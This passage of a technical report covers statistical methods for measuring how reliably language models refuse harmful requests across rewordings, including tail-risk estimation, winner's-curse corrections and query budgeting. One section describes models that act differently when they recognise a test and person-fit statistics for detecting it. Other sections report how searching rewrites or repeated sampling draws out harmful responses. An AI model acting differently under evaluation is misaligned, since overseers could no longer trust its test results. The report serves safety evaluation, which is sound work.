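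### When a rewording becomes another request

A rewording can make a request milder, vaguer or more specific. If a model then responds differently, the tester is comparing its responses to two different requests rather than to two phrasings of the same request.

Changes of meaning can greatly inflate the phrasing spread. Suppose the true spread is 0.5, but one phrasing in ten has lost part of its meaning and become 3 units easier to refuse. The standard deviation of all the difficulties is then about 1.0. Because the family model's normal distribution is symmetric, it would also predict too many unusually hard phrasings, even though the drift only made phrasings easier.

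The direction of the distortion depends partly on how the judge grades. If rewording has made a request harmless and the model answers it helpfully, a judge that compares the response with the original request should label it safe. A judge that is given only the reworded prompt and a loose definition of harm may flag the same response, even though it would be useless for the original purpose.

Testers have several ways to check that the intent has survived.

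| Check | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Similarity of the text | One changed word can reverse the meaning, while a good translation may share no words |
| Rating by a language model | It may misread the same phrasings as the judge, or be the same model |
| Rating by people | Slow, and needs fluent speakers for translations |

The canonical-prompt study combined the first two. It accepted machine-made paraphrases only if their text was neither too similar to the original nor too different from it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rated whether each reworded request kept its intent. It judged that the intent was kept in 91.9% of paraphrases, 93.8% of Chinese translations, 94.1% of requests mixing English and Chinese, and 82.4% of indirect questions. About 8% of the paraphrases passed the text check but failed the rating. The low figure for indirect questions suggests that models complied with them less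 often partly because some had become abstract questions.

Limiting the analysis to forms that kept the original intent barely changed the study's main result. The share of requests on which Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in at least one form fell from 27.8% to 25.9%, still far above the 14.9% on which it failed in the canonical phrasing. The share did not change for GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3. The same model rated both intent and harmful compliance, so the check isn't fully independent, but changes in meaning would have to be much more common than the ratings indicate to explain the gap.

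Human raters can catch mistakes that matter for individual requests, such as the mistranslated car-theft request in the ten-language study. Raters should judge the phrasings without seeing the models' responses. Otherwise they may look harder for changes of meaning when a result is surprising, which would bias the selection of phrasings that remain.

### When the rewriting model refuses

Many testers use a language model to write the paraphrases, but that model may refuse to reword the most harmful requests or soften them without any notice. The resulting phrasings are therefore not a random sample.

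Suppose a rewriting model refuses to reword the most serious quarter of the requests, so the test leaves them out. If the model under test gives safe responses to 99% of phrasings of these requests and 90% of the rest, its true average is 92.25%, but the measured average will be 90%. If the model handled the serious requests worse than the rest, the test would overstate its average instead. When the rewriting model softens requests rather than refusing them, the problem is harder to notice because the dataset still looks complete.

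Dropping the requests that a rewriting model refuses can also distort comparisons between models. The rewriting model probably tends to refuse the same requests as other models from its developer. If so, dropping these requests would remove some of those models' best results and put them at a disadvantage.

The canonical-prompt study used translation software, which doesn't refuse to reword requests but produces only some of the ways people write, and so narrows the phrasing distribution. Human writers could produce a wider range but would cost more. Testers who use a language model should record every refused or rejected rewording. They can then compare refusal rates on the canonical phrasings between requests with a full set of rewordings and requests without one. A large difference would mean that the remaining phrasings give a biased average.

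### Models that behave differently in a test

Language models can sometimes recognise that a prompt comes from an evaluation. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested also refused more, and experiments in which changing a model's internal representation of being evaluated changed its compliance with harmful requests. The first kind of evidence is hard to interpret causally because, as *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) points out, responses that mention testing may differ from those that don't in other ways that also affect refusal.

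A model that refuses more often when it recognises a test could appear sensitive to wording if some phrasings resemble test prompts more than others. Benchmarks' canonical phrasings have been public for years, so a model might recognise and refuse them but comply with an unfamiliar paraphrase. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the difference in refusals between canonical and reworded requests arises this way.

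*Person-fit statistics* look for signs of unusual behaviour in the pattern of labels. Examination boards use them to find candidates who may have cheated, for example because they answered hard questions correctly and failed easy ones. The statistic l_z starts with the log-likelihood of a model's labels,

l = Σ [x_i ln P_i + (1 − x_i) ln(1 − P_i)],

where x_i is 1 for a safe response and P_i is the probability of one at the model's estimated θ. Subtracting the expected value of l and dividing by its standard deviation gives l_z. A strongly negative value means that the pattern is improbable for a model with that θ.

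Suppose a model's predicted chances of refusing four requests are 95%, 90%, 50% and 20%. If it refuses only the first two, l_z is 0.6. If it refuses only the last two, l_z is −5.5, although the refusal rate is 50% in both cases.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the statistic on 196 direct requests from HarmBench. They used system prompts to tell models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The extra caution applied to every request, only to the harm category where the model was weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers flagged any run whose l_z was below that of 90% of 171 ordinary models, which fixes the false-positive rate at 10%.

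| Where the model was more cautious | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| Weakest harm category | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Requests with a trigger phrase | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Every request | 11 of 31 (35%) |

Person-fit works poorly when a model is more cautious than usual on every request, because its responses look like those of a normal but stricter model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore also compared each model's θ on a 40-request test with an earlier estimate. This comparison caught 84% of these cases, and the two methods together caught 94–97% of each kind. But the comparison works only if the earlier estimate reflects the model's ordinary behaviour, because a model that was equally cautious in the earlier test would show no shift.

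The detection rates are also imprecise because they come from about 30 runs of each kind. The 95% interval for the 90% figure runs from about 74% to 98%. A false-positive rate of 10% is high if selective caution is rare. If 5% of models were selectively cautious and the test detected 94% of them, two-thirds of the flagged models would not actually be selectively cautious.

The cautious models in this experiment were following a system prompt. A model trained to behave differently in tests might produce more natural patterns. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not claim that their methods would detect a model trained to evade them.

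A low l_z can also have innocent explanations. A model may be unusually strict about one kind of harm, or the judge may have wrongly flagged responses to easy requests. With paraphrases, ordinary variation between phrasings would also lower l_z, unless the item response model used to calculate P_i included e and u. A low value is a reason to read the responses, and perhaps to test the same requests in prompts that look more like ordinary use.

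## How can the risk from the worst phrasings be estimated?

A model that refuses the average phrasing of a request 95% of the time may still comply readily with a few unusual ones. These matter most when people can search for, reuse and share them. Estimating their effect is harder than estimating an average, partly because "the worst phrasing" can mean several things.

### Three meanings of "worst"

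A *quantile* of the phrasing distribution is the refusal probability below which a stated share of phrasings fall. For example, a tester might report that the model refuses the hardest 1% of phrasings less than 38% of the time. This figure depends on the phrasing distribution and the chosen share, but not on how many phrasings the tester tries.

The *worst of K draws* is the lowest refusal probability among K randomly sampled phrasings. Adding draws can lower this figure but never raise it, so it means little without K. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) applied the same approach to the quality of Llama 2 70B Chat's answers, rather than to refusal. The model's average score on the worst paraphrase fell from 29.2 with one paraphrase to 14.0 with five and 9.4 with eleven.

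The *worst an adversary could find* is the lowest refusal probability among all the wordings that a capable person or search program could reach.

Random sampling can estimate a quantile or the worst of K draws, because both are properties of the distribution being sampled, but it can't put an upper limit on the risk from an adversary. If a model reliably refuses all of 1,000 randomly drawn phrasings, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the phrasings in that distribution defeat it. But an adversary needs only one such phrasing, doesn't draw at random, and can use wordings that the tester's distribution would never produce. The worst phrasing in the sample does set a lower limit on the risk, since an adversary could use it too.

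A deliberate search for failures, by contrast, can find extreme ones but doesn't reveal how probable they are under any stated distribution of prompts, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that a search may find failures too rare to occur in practice, and may miss others by looking in the wrong places. A tester who uses both methods should report the results separately.

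### The hardest phrasings in the family example

In the worked example of the family model, a language model with θ = 1 received a request with b = −1, a = 1.5, s = 1 and no model-by-phrasing interaction. It refused a phrasing with probability σ(3 − 1.5e), where e is how much harder the phrasing is than average and follows a standard normal distribution. The table shows this probability further out in the upper tail of e.

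| Phrasing | e | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 95% |
| Start of the hardest 5% | 1.64 | 63% |
| Expected hardest of 25 | 1.97 | 51% |
| Start of the hardest 1% | 2.33 | 38% |
| Expected hardest of 1,000 | 3.24 | 13% |

The rows for 25 and 1,000 phrasings use the average value of the largest e in a sample of that size, but any particular sample may differ a lot. In 95% of samples of 25 phrasings, the refusal probability for the hardest phrasing is between about 16% and 80%.

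The interaction u would lower these figures, because a phrasing can then also be hard for reasons specific to one language model. With ω = 1, that model refuses about 37% of the time at the expected worst of 25 phrasings and 5.5% at the expected worst of 1,000.

If someone tries 25 random phrasings once each, the chance of at least one harmful response depends only on the family's average refusal rate of 90.3%, and is 1 − 0.903²⁵, or 92%. Using the 95% refusal rate for the average phrasing would greatly underestimate this chance, at about 70%. The hardest phrasing matters more once somebody has identified it, because they can send it repeatedly or publish it for others to use.

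### How much depends on the bell curve

The figure for 1,000 phrasings depends mostly on the assumption that e is normally distributed. The next table keeps the mean of e at 0 and its standard deviation at 1, but changes the shape of the distribution. A uniform distribution has an upper limit, while a double-exponential distribution produces extreme values more often than a normal one.

| Distribution of e | Refusal at expected hardest of 25 | Refusal at expected hardest of 1,000 |
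|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 65% | 60% |
| Normal | 51% | 13% |
| Double exponential | 42% | 1.5% |

A tester with 25 phrasings of one request would have little chance of telling these three distributions apart. The choice of distribution makes a moderate difference to predictions for 25 phrasings, but for 1,000 it determines whether the model is predicted to usually refuse the hardest phrasing or hardly ever refuse it.

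The phrasing spread s is uncertain too, with a standard error of at least 14% when the tester estimates it from 25 phrasings. Moving s by 14% in either direction changes the 13% to 7% or 24%.

Some kinds of phrasing may also be so rare that a small sample is likely to miss them. Suppose one phrasing in 200 belongs to an unusual kind with e = 4, which the model refuses only 5% of the time. A sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain several of these, but a sample of 25 has an 88% chance of containing none, in which case no fit to those 25 phrasings could reveal them.

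The normal distribution is even less useful for estimating what an adversary could find. It has no upper limit, so with enough phrasings the predicted refusal probability approaches zero for every language model and every request with any spread. That prediction follows from the chosen formula rather than from evidence about the models.

### The phrasing that looks worst is partly unlucky

The calculations so far have used true refusal probabilities, but a tester has only observed rates. The lowest observed rate tends to be lower than the lowest true probability.

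Suppose a model refuses each of 25 phrasings of a request 95% of the time, and the tester collects ten responses to each. The chance that a given phrasing gets two or more harmful responses is 8.6%. The chance that at least one of the 25 does is 1 − 0.914²⁵, or 89%. The tester will therefore probably observe a refusal rate of 80% or less for at least one phrasing, even though the true rate for every phrasing is 95%. On average, the lowest of the 25 observed rates would be 78%.

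Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes the same bias in leaderboards, where the top model's score is too high on average because luck helped it rank first. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured the bias in choosing prompts. A language model wrote four new versions of an instruction, and the researchers compared the score used to select the best version with that version's score on 600 separate test items. Across nine settings, the inflation was about as large as sampling noise would predict.

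*Shrinkage* is one way to correct the bias. It pulls each observed rate towards the average, as the family model does with phrasing difficulties. A simple version assumes that harm probabilities across phrasings follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β. After k harmful responses in n repeats, the estimated harm probability is

(α + k)/(α + β + n).

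A phrasing with two harmful responses in ten has a raw rate of 20%. If the average harm probability is 5%, the estimate for this phrasing is 12.5% when harm probabilities vary a good deal between phrasings (α = 0.5, β = 9.5, for a standard deviation of 6.6 points) and 6.4% when they vary little (α = 5, β = 95, for a standard deviation of 2.2 points).

Shrinkage needs no extra queries, because analysts use all the phrasings together to estimate how much they vary. But the results depend on the assumed distribution. If a few phrasings are far more dangerous than the rest, a bell-shaped prior will pull their estimates too close to the average and make the model look safer than it is.

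The other correction is to collect *fresh repeats*. The tester uses the original responses only to choose a phrasing, then samples new responses to that phrasing and reports the rate among the new responses alone. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends the same separation for researchers who try several prompts and keep the best. In the example above, 50 fresh repeats would give a rate of 95% on average, with a standard error of about 3 points.

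New responses to the phrasing that looked worst give an unbiased estimate of the model's refusal rate on that phrasing, but another phrasing may be worse. The refusal rate on the worst of the 25 is therefore, on average, somewhat lower than the new estimate. A tester who retests five phrasings and reports the lowest new rate brings back some of the original bias. If the judge consistently mislabels responses to one phrasing, collecting new responses won't correct that error.

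Shrinkage also matters for requests that have not yet produced a harmful response. If a request has a 0.5% chance of producing one on each attempt, there is a 61% chance of seeing none in 100 attempts but a 99% chance of seeing at least one in 1,000. With none in the first 100, its raw rate would be zero, which wrongly implies that it will never produce a harmful response.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 159 HarmBench requests, two language models, two judges and three automated ways of varying prompts. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests that a model would fail to refuse at least once in 1,000 attempts. Predictions from the raw rates were off by 12.04 percentage points on average. Fitting a beta distribution across requests reduced the average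 error to 1.66 points.

Their best formula predicts the share of requests that will not have failed after N attempts by multiplying the share that have not failed after n attempts by (n/N)^α. For example, if 40% of requests have not failed after 100 attempts and α = 0.4, the formula predicts that about 16% will not have failed after 1,000. A small α means that many requests have harm probabilities near zero, so further attempts add failures slowly. They tested the formula by extrapolating by a factor of ten. Larger factors would rely more heavily on the shape of the beta distribution near zero, where there are few data.

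### Measuring very small harm probabilities

A tester can't distinguish a harm probability of one in a thousand from one in a million with only ten responses to a phrasing. To estimate a probability of one in ten thousand by plain sampling, with a standard error of a tenth of its value, the tester needs about a million responses to that phrasing.

*Importance sampling* reduces this cost. The tester samples responses from a substitute model that gives harmful ones more often, then corrects for the substitution. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use the estimator

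ĥ = (1/k) Σ [P(x_i)/Q(x_i)] y_i.

Here x₁ to x_k are responses sampled from the substitute. P(x_i) is the probability that the model under test would produce response x_i to the phrasing, and Q(x_i) is the probability that the substitute would. The label y_i is 1 if the judge finds the response harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge flags 300 of 500 responses, and P(x_i)/Q(x_i) averages 0.0002 over those 300. The estimate is then 300 × 0.0002/500, or 0.00012.

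The correction works because the substitute produces each response with probability Q, so multiplying by P/Q cancels Q and leaves P, the response's probability under the model under test. The estimate is therefore right on average, provided the substitute can produce every harmful response that the model under test can. A single estimate can still be far off. If the substitute almost never produces a harmful response that the model under test gives more readily, most runs will miss that response and give an estimate that is too low.

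Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against plain sampling with 10,000 responses per request. Their estimates were similar and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The check is weakest for the rarest failures. At a harm probability of 0.0001, 10,000 responses contain one harmful response on average, and a count of one is consistent with a true probability from about 0.000003 to 0.0006. The comparison also left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful responses.

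Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) obtained less favourable results for this method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They compared its estimates with plain sampling for Llama 3.1 8B in three categories of harm, with 1,024 samples per estimate. The importance sampling estimates differed from the reference values by 31%, 44% and 129%.

Their own method was off by 14%, 16% and 26%. It samples only from the model under test, pausing at intervals before the responses are complete. At each pause, it makes more copies of the partial responses that seem more likely to become harmful and drops some of the others, adjusting the weights to keep the total probability the same. Each comparison used only five runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

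Importance sampling requires the model's weights, because the tester has to build the substitute and calculate P for every response. The best-performing form of weighted ensemble sampling also needs access to the model's internal states. Developers can use these methods on their own models, and anyone can use them on open-weight models, but outside testers can't use them on a model available only through an ordinary API.

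Eshra and colleagues' method needs only prompts and responses. It estimates a small probability by multiplying larger ones. For example, three successive steps with a 10% probability each give 0.1% overall. They used it to find prompts that made models write at excessive length. Applying it to refusals would require a graded measure of how close a response is to being harmful, and a way to generate natural phrasings instead of the artificial strings of words in their test.

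### Twenty-five rewrites of 309 requests

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to measure how much rewording changes the harm probability. They started with 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark with its own judge. xAI's Grok-3 refused to reword four requests related to biological security and wrote 25 ordinary rewrites of each of the other 309, for a total of 7,725.

The rewrites often changed the harm probability by several orders of magnitude. For one of two randomly picked requests shown in the paper, the estimated harm probability for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.00000013 with the original wording and 0.28 with the most harmful of the 25 rewrites. The probabilities were 0.00000093 and 0.19 for Phi-4, and 0.0002 and 0.45 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

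On the logit scale, these differences are about 15, 12 and 8. In the family example, the easiest and hardest of 26 phrasings would differ by only about 6. If this request is typical, phrasings vary much more than the example assumed, or their distribution is much less like a bell curve. The smallest estimates are unreliable, but even large errors in them would not change this conclusion. If Llama's true probability of harm in the original wording were a hundred times higher than estimated, the difference would still be about 10.

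The researchers then checked the rewrites with the highest estimates by sampling from the models directly. For 100 of the requests, they collected 100 responses to the original wording and 100 to the worst rewrite. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful response.

| Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
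| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17% | 64% |

These responses appear to be new samples, separate from those used to choose the rewrites. If so, the figures are not biased by the winner's curse as the original estimates are. But they compare one unselected wording with the worst of 25, so they don't show that rewording makes a model less safe on average.

Picking the worst of 25 rewrites also favours those that the judge misreads or whose meaning has changed, and the same judge graded both stages. Angell and colleagues describe the rewrites as generally equivalent in meaning but report no systematic check. These problems could explain part of the increase, though they would have to be very common to explain a rise of 50 points.

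The same study shows that repeating a request without rewording it can also draw out harmful responses. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the original requests. After 10,000 responses to each request at temperature 1.0, it had given at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them. Some of these may be judging errors, since a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 safe responses would mark 63% of requests as failed even if every response were safe. Qwen 2.5 7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%, so models that look equally safe after one response can differ after many.

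### Forecasting beyond the phrasings tested

We can use the harm probabilities of a sample of phrasings to predict the highest harm probability in a larger set. If F(t) is the share of phrasings with a harm probability of at most t, the chance that at least one of K random phrasings has a harm probability above t is 1 − F(t)^K. For example, if 1% of phrasings have a harm probability above 10%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 random phrasings does.

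Angell and colleagues tested this formula by estimating F from a random 30% of their rewrites and predicting the worst cases among the other 70%. The predictions were close, but the random split put rewrites of almost every request on both sides, so the test covered only new phrasings of requests already used to estimate F.

The formula also assumes that the K phrasings are drawn independently from the whole pool, which is wrong for someone who keeps rewording one request. Suppose that 10% of the phrasings are dangerous for one request in ten, and none are dangerous for the other requests. Overall, 1% of phrasings are dangerous, and the formula gives a 63% chance that 100 draws from the pool include at least one of them. For 100 phrasings of one randomly chosen request, the chance is only about 10%, because nine requests in ten have no dangerous phrasings. The tester therefore needs a separate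 F for each request, which the family model can provide.

An F taken directly from the sample also can't predict anything worse than the worst phrasing already observed. *Extreme value theory*, a branch of statistics used to estimate the size of rare floods, can extrapolate beyond that. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type and call their five-step procedure the *Gumbel-tail method*.

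1. Sample a few hundred prompts and estimate the harm probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p but spreads out values near 0 and 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each is. In a sample of 1,000, the highest score is roughly a one-in-1,000 event and the tenth highest a one-in-100 event.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = Aψ + B, where S is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
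5. Extend the line to S = 1/n to predict the worst of n prompts, and convert the score back into a probability.

Suppose the line passes through a harm probability of 1% at one prompt in 100 and 5% at one in 1,000. The values of −log p are then 4.6 and 3.0, so the second is 0.65 times the first. Because the line is straight in ψ, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by 0.65 again. The predicted harm probability is therefore 14% at one prompt in 10,000 and 28% at one in 100,000.

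Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared the method, which uses only the ten highest scores in a sample, with a bell curve fitted to all the scores.

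| | Gumbel-tail method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, but most of the probabilities were so small that the average error was less than 2 percentage points. The lower row of the table may matter more for safety, because a forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is. The bell curve's forecasts were too low about twice as often, presumably because the many ordinary scores in the middle determined its shape.

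These results are mostly about the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but isn't the probability of harmful help in general. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole responses and checked them for a relevant keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten, but this was about 17 percentage points because the probabilities in this test were much larger. The test excluded any substance for which at least one prompt in a sample of 100 produced the keyword in half or more of its responses. All the tests drew the sample and the later prompts from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say that real adversaries may adapt their prompts, which the forecasts do not cover.

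The method did worse on prompts from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots. They measured risk as the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models.

They trace the errors to three causes. Sampling noise usually makes the forecast slightly too high. Curvature in the tail can make it too high or too low. For example, a straight line gives values that are too low if extreme scores are more common than the line predicts. Rare kinds of prompt that are missing from the sample make the forecast too low, as with the one phrasing in 200 described earlier.

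This may explain why the two studies disagree about the direction of the error. Jones and colleagues' prompts for each substance all came from one language model with one set of instructions, so they were probably much alike, whereas WildChat prompts come from many people with different purposes. Paraphrases of one request by one program are more like Jones and colleagues' prompts. Forecasts from such paraphrases may work well for further paraphrases by the same program but still be too low for prompts that users write.

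### Combining tail methods with item response models

Studies of rare failures and item response studies have developed separately. No published study seems to have combined the two approaches as proposed here.

Testers with access to weights could estimate a harm probability h for each language model m, request i and phrasing k, and fit the family model to those estimates instead of to yes-or-no labels:

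log((1 − h_mik)/h_mik) = a_i(θ_m − b_i − e_ik) + u_mik + error.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a safe response, and the error term allows for noise in the estimate of h. The main advantage is that phrasings would give information even when every sampled response is safe. Two phrasings with harm probabilities of 0.001 and 0.000001 would both nearly always produce ten safe responses out of ten, but their log-odds differ by 6.9.

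The analyst could then examine the tail of the phrasing effects e. Twenty-five phrasings of one request contain almost no information about one-in-1,000 events, but the analyst can pool the effects from all requests after dividing each effect by its request's spread s_i. A dataset as large as the 309 requests with 25 rewrites each would have about 77 phrasings in its top 1%, enough to fit a tail line. Pooling assumes that the tail has the same shape for every request after this division, which the analyst would need to check, for example by comparing categories of harm.

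The tail line would also test the assumption that e is normal. If e were exactly normal in the worked example, a Gumbel line through the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 phrasings would predict a refusal probability of 6.4% at one in 10,000, close to the true 7.1%. A large disagreement between the two methods on real data would therefore be a reason to replace the normal distribution with a heavier-tailed one.

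Combining the methods might also help with models whose weights are private. Testers could estimate the phrasing effects on open-weight models, then use ordinary labels to place a private model on the θ scale and predict which phrasings it is likely to fail on. This would work only if phrasings that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. If the interaction u is large, the predictions would be of little use for finding the private model's own worst phrasings.

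The proposal also assumes that the logistic curve holds well beyond the range that ordinary refusal data test. Those data mostly fall between about 5% and 95%, a range of 6 on the logit scale, while the estimates from the rewriting experiment cover 15 or more. A single discrimination for each request may not hold over such a range. Testers also cannot measure harm probabilities far below the rate at which the judge wrongly flags safe responses, no matter how many samples they take.

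The analyst could test whether the combined model predicts better than its parts by comparing it with the plain family model and with a tail line fitted without any item response model, all on the same held-back phrasings. For example, if the combined model predicts that 1% of new phrasings have a harm probability above 10%, about 50 of 5,000 held-back phrasings should exceed that level.

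## How should a limited number of queries be spent?

A tester limited to 1,000 queries to a language model could send 1,000 different requests once each, send ten phrasings of each of 100 requests, or send one phrasing of each of 100 requests ten times. These plans give averages of different precision, and only the plan with several phrasings of each request can show how much wording matters.

### Requests, phrasings and repeats

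*Generalizability theory*, which psychologists developed in the 1970s, is a standard tool for deciding how to spend a limited number of queries. It treats anything about a test that could reasonably have been different, such as the wording of a prompt or the choice of judge, as a *facet*. The variance that each facet adds to the results is its *variance component*. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, describes a pilot called a *G-study*, which estimates the variance components, and then a *D-study*, which uses them to predict how precise other designs would be.

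Suppose the refusal probability varies among phrasings of the same request with a variance of 0.03, which is a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. Random variation between repeats of one phrasing has a variance of 0.06. With K phrasings and R repeats of each, the estimated refusal rate for one request has variance

0.03/K + 0.06/(KR).

Averaging over 100 fixed requests divides this variance by 100. Ten repeats of one phrasing give a variance of (0.03 + 0.006)/100, or 0.00036, and a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. One repeat of ten phrasings gives (0.003 + 0.006)/100, or 0.00009, and a standard error of 0.95 points. Even unlimited repeats of one phrasing would leave a standard error of 1.7 points from the choice of phrasing.

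The calculation treats the 100 requests as the only ones of interest. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US standards institute NIST, calls performance on such a fixed set *benchmark accuracy* and performance on the wider population of similar questions *generalized accuracy*. Differences between requests also add error to an estimate of generalized accuracy. If the model refuses 85% of the time on average, a single label has a total variance of 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, which leaves 0.0375 for differences between requests. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for 1,000 queries.

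| Requests × phrasings × repeats | Average over the requests tested | Average over similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 × 10 | 1.90 | 2.71 |
| 100 × 5 × 2 | 1.10 | 2.22 |
| 100 × 10 × 1 | 0.95 | 2.16 |
| 1,000 × 1 × 1 | 0.95 | 1.13 |

New requests are the best use of queries for estimating the average refusal rate across similar requests. But harmful requests suitable for testing are scarce, and a test with one phrasing per request can't measure how much refusal varies with phrasing. If the set of requests is fixed and each gets ten queries, trying ten phrasings once each gives the most precise average. Trying five phrasings twice each is slightly less precise, but it lets the tester separate the effect of wording from random variation between responses.

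Repeats are more worthwhile when phrasings are expensive to write and check. The most economical number of repeats per phrasing is √(c × V_repeat/V_phrasing), where c is the cost of preparing a phrasing divided by the cost of a query. With the variances above and c = 8, this is √(8 × 2), or 4. If the tester sends the same phrasings to many language models, the preparation cost per model falls, so c is lower and fewer repeats are worthwhile.

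The formula also assumes that phrasing effects are independent between requests. If every request appears in the same ten forms, such as translations into ten languages, some of the variance comes from the forms, and the tester can reduce it only by adding more forms, not more requests.

### What pilot studies have found

The judge may be the largest source of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed 141 responses from four language models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judges graded each response under several versions of the grading instructions. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Disagreements between judges about particular responses added 16.7%, and differences in how the judges reacted to the instructions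 added 12.4%.

Using three judges with three versions of the instructions would cut the standard error by a projected 49%, at nine times the grading cost. Using five versions with eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. These figures don't measure the effect of rewording requests, because only the judge's instructions varied. But they support the advice in *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, that adding items doesn't help if the problem is disagreement between raters.

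More data can make a result more misleading when a test relies on one judge. Messing ran simulations with language model judges' scores for pairs of chatbot responses, treating the average over three judges and five sets of instructions as the true value. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% intervals based on one judge and one set of instructions covered that value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the answer that judge would give.

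Messing compared ways to split a fixed query budget on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that needs no judge. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a pilot-based plan that added new questions until they ran out and then added new wordings. Kishore found a similar pattern, in simulated data, for language models rating the appropriateness of short messages by learners of English. Five repeats under one configuration raised a reliability coefficient from 0.74 to 0.78, while four gradings spread over two models and two prompts raised it to 0.88.

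A small pilot can be too noisy to guide a design. With four prompts, Kishore's estimate of the variance between prompts was 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore therefore recommends six to ten wordings. Gringras (2026) had the same difficulty in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, with six language models, four safety benchmarks and four ways of deploying the models. The generalizability coefficient, the share of variance in models' scores that reflects lasting differences between them, was 0.251. Its 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.879, so the combined safety score could be anything from useless to very reliable.

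### PromptEval

Testers can estimate how much scores vary between phrasings without sending every phrasing. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, which estimates how one language model's score varies over many *prompt templates*, the wordings into which a tester inserts each benchmark question. A full test of 250 questions with 100 templates would take 25,000 queries, but PromptEval uses a few hundred.

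The probability of a correct answer to question j with template i is

σ(θ_i − β_j),

where β_j is the question's difficulty and θ_i is how well the language model does with the template. There is only one language model, so the templates take the role of test-takers. The procedure has four steps.

1. Pick a template with the fewest queries so far, and pair it with one of the least-used questions that it hasn't yet been paired with. Repeat until the budget runs out.
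2. Send these prompts and fit θ and β to the graded answers by logistic regression.
3. Estimate each template's score by combining the observed answers with predicted probabilities for the questions not asked.
4. Sort the estimated scores. With 100 templates, the fifth lowest is the 5% quantile.

Estimates of θ made separately for each template are imprecise when there are few queries per template. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore also tried predicting θ from features of the template, such as its punctuation or its *embedding* (a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text).

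PromptEval was tested on MMLU, BIG-bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) and LMentry (simple language tasks), with 100 to 259 templates per task and budgets of 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 queries. Every version of PromptEval estimated the distribution of scores better than plain averages did. 200 queries, about 1% of a full test, were enough to estimate the median accurately, but extreme quantiles usually needed more.

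Plain averages do badly when each template has few answers. With 100 templates, 200 queries provide two answers per template, so a template's raw score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Even with 1,600 queries, or 16 per template, the 5% quantile of the raw scores would be about 62% if every template had a true score of 80%. PromptEval avoids much of this error by using all the answers to estimate each template's score. Like other forms of shrinkage, though, it may pull an unusually bad template's score too close to the rest.

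These were all tests of capability, and no published study seems to have applied PromptEval to refusals. In the closest use, Maia Polo and colleagues wrote 100 versions of a judge's instructions and estimated the distribution of scores for four language models from about 2% of the possible gradings. The ranking of the four models changed in 36% of the versions. A tester could use the same method to measure how much a judge's instructions affect refusal scores.

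PromptEval is harder to apply to phrasings of harmful requests, because a template can be reused for every question but a paraphrase of a fraud request can't be reused for a weapons request. It would therefore work for named forms of rewording, such as translations or indirect questions, but with ordinary paraphrases each θ would be estimated from a single request. Predicting θ from embeddings would give similarly worded paraphrases similar values, which might help if similar wordings affect refusal similarly. The formula also has no interaction between template and question, so it can't capture how the phrasings that models fail to refuse vary from request to request.

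### Choosing the most informative requests

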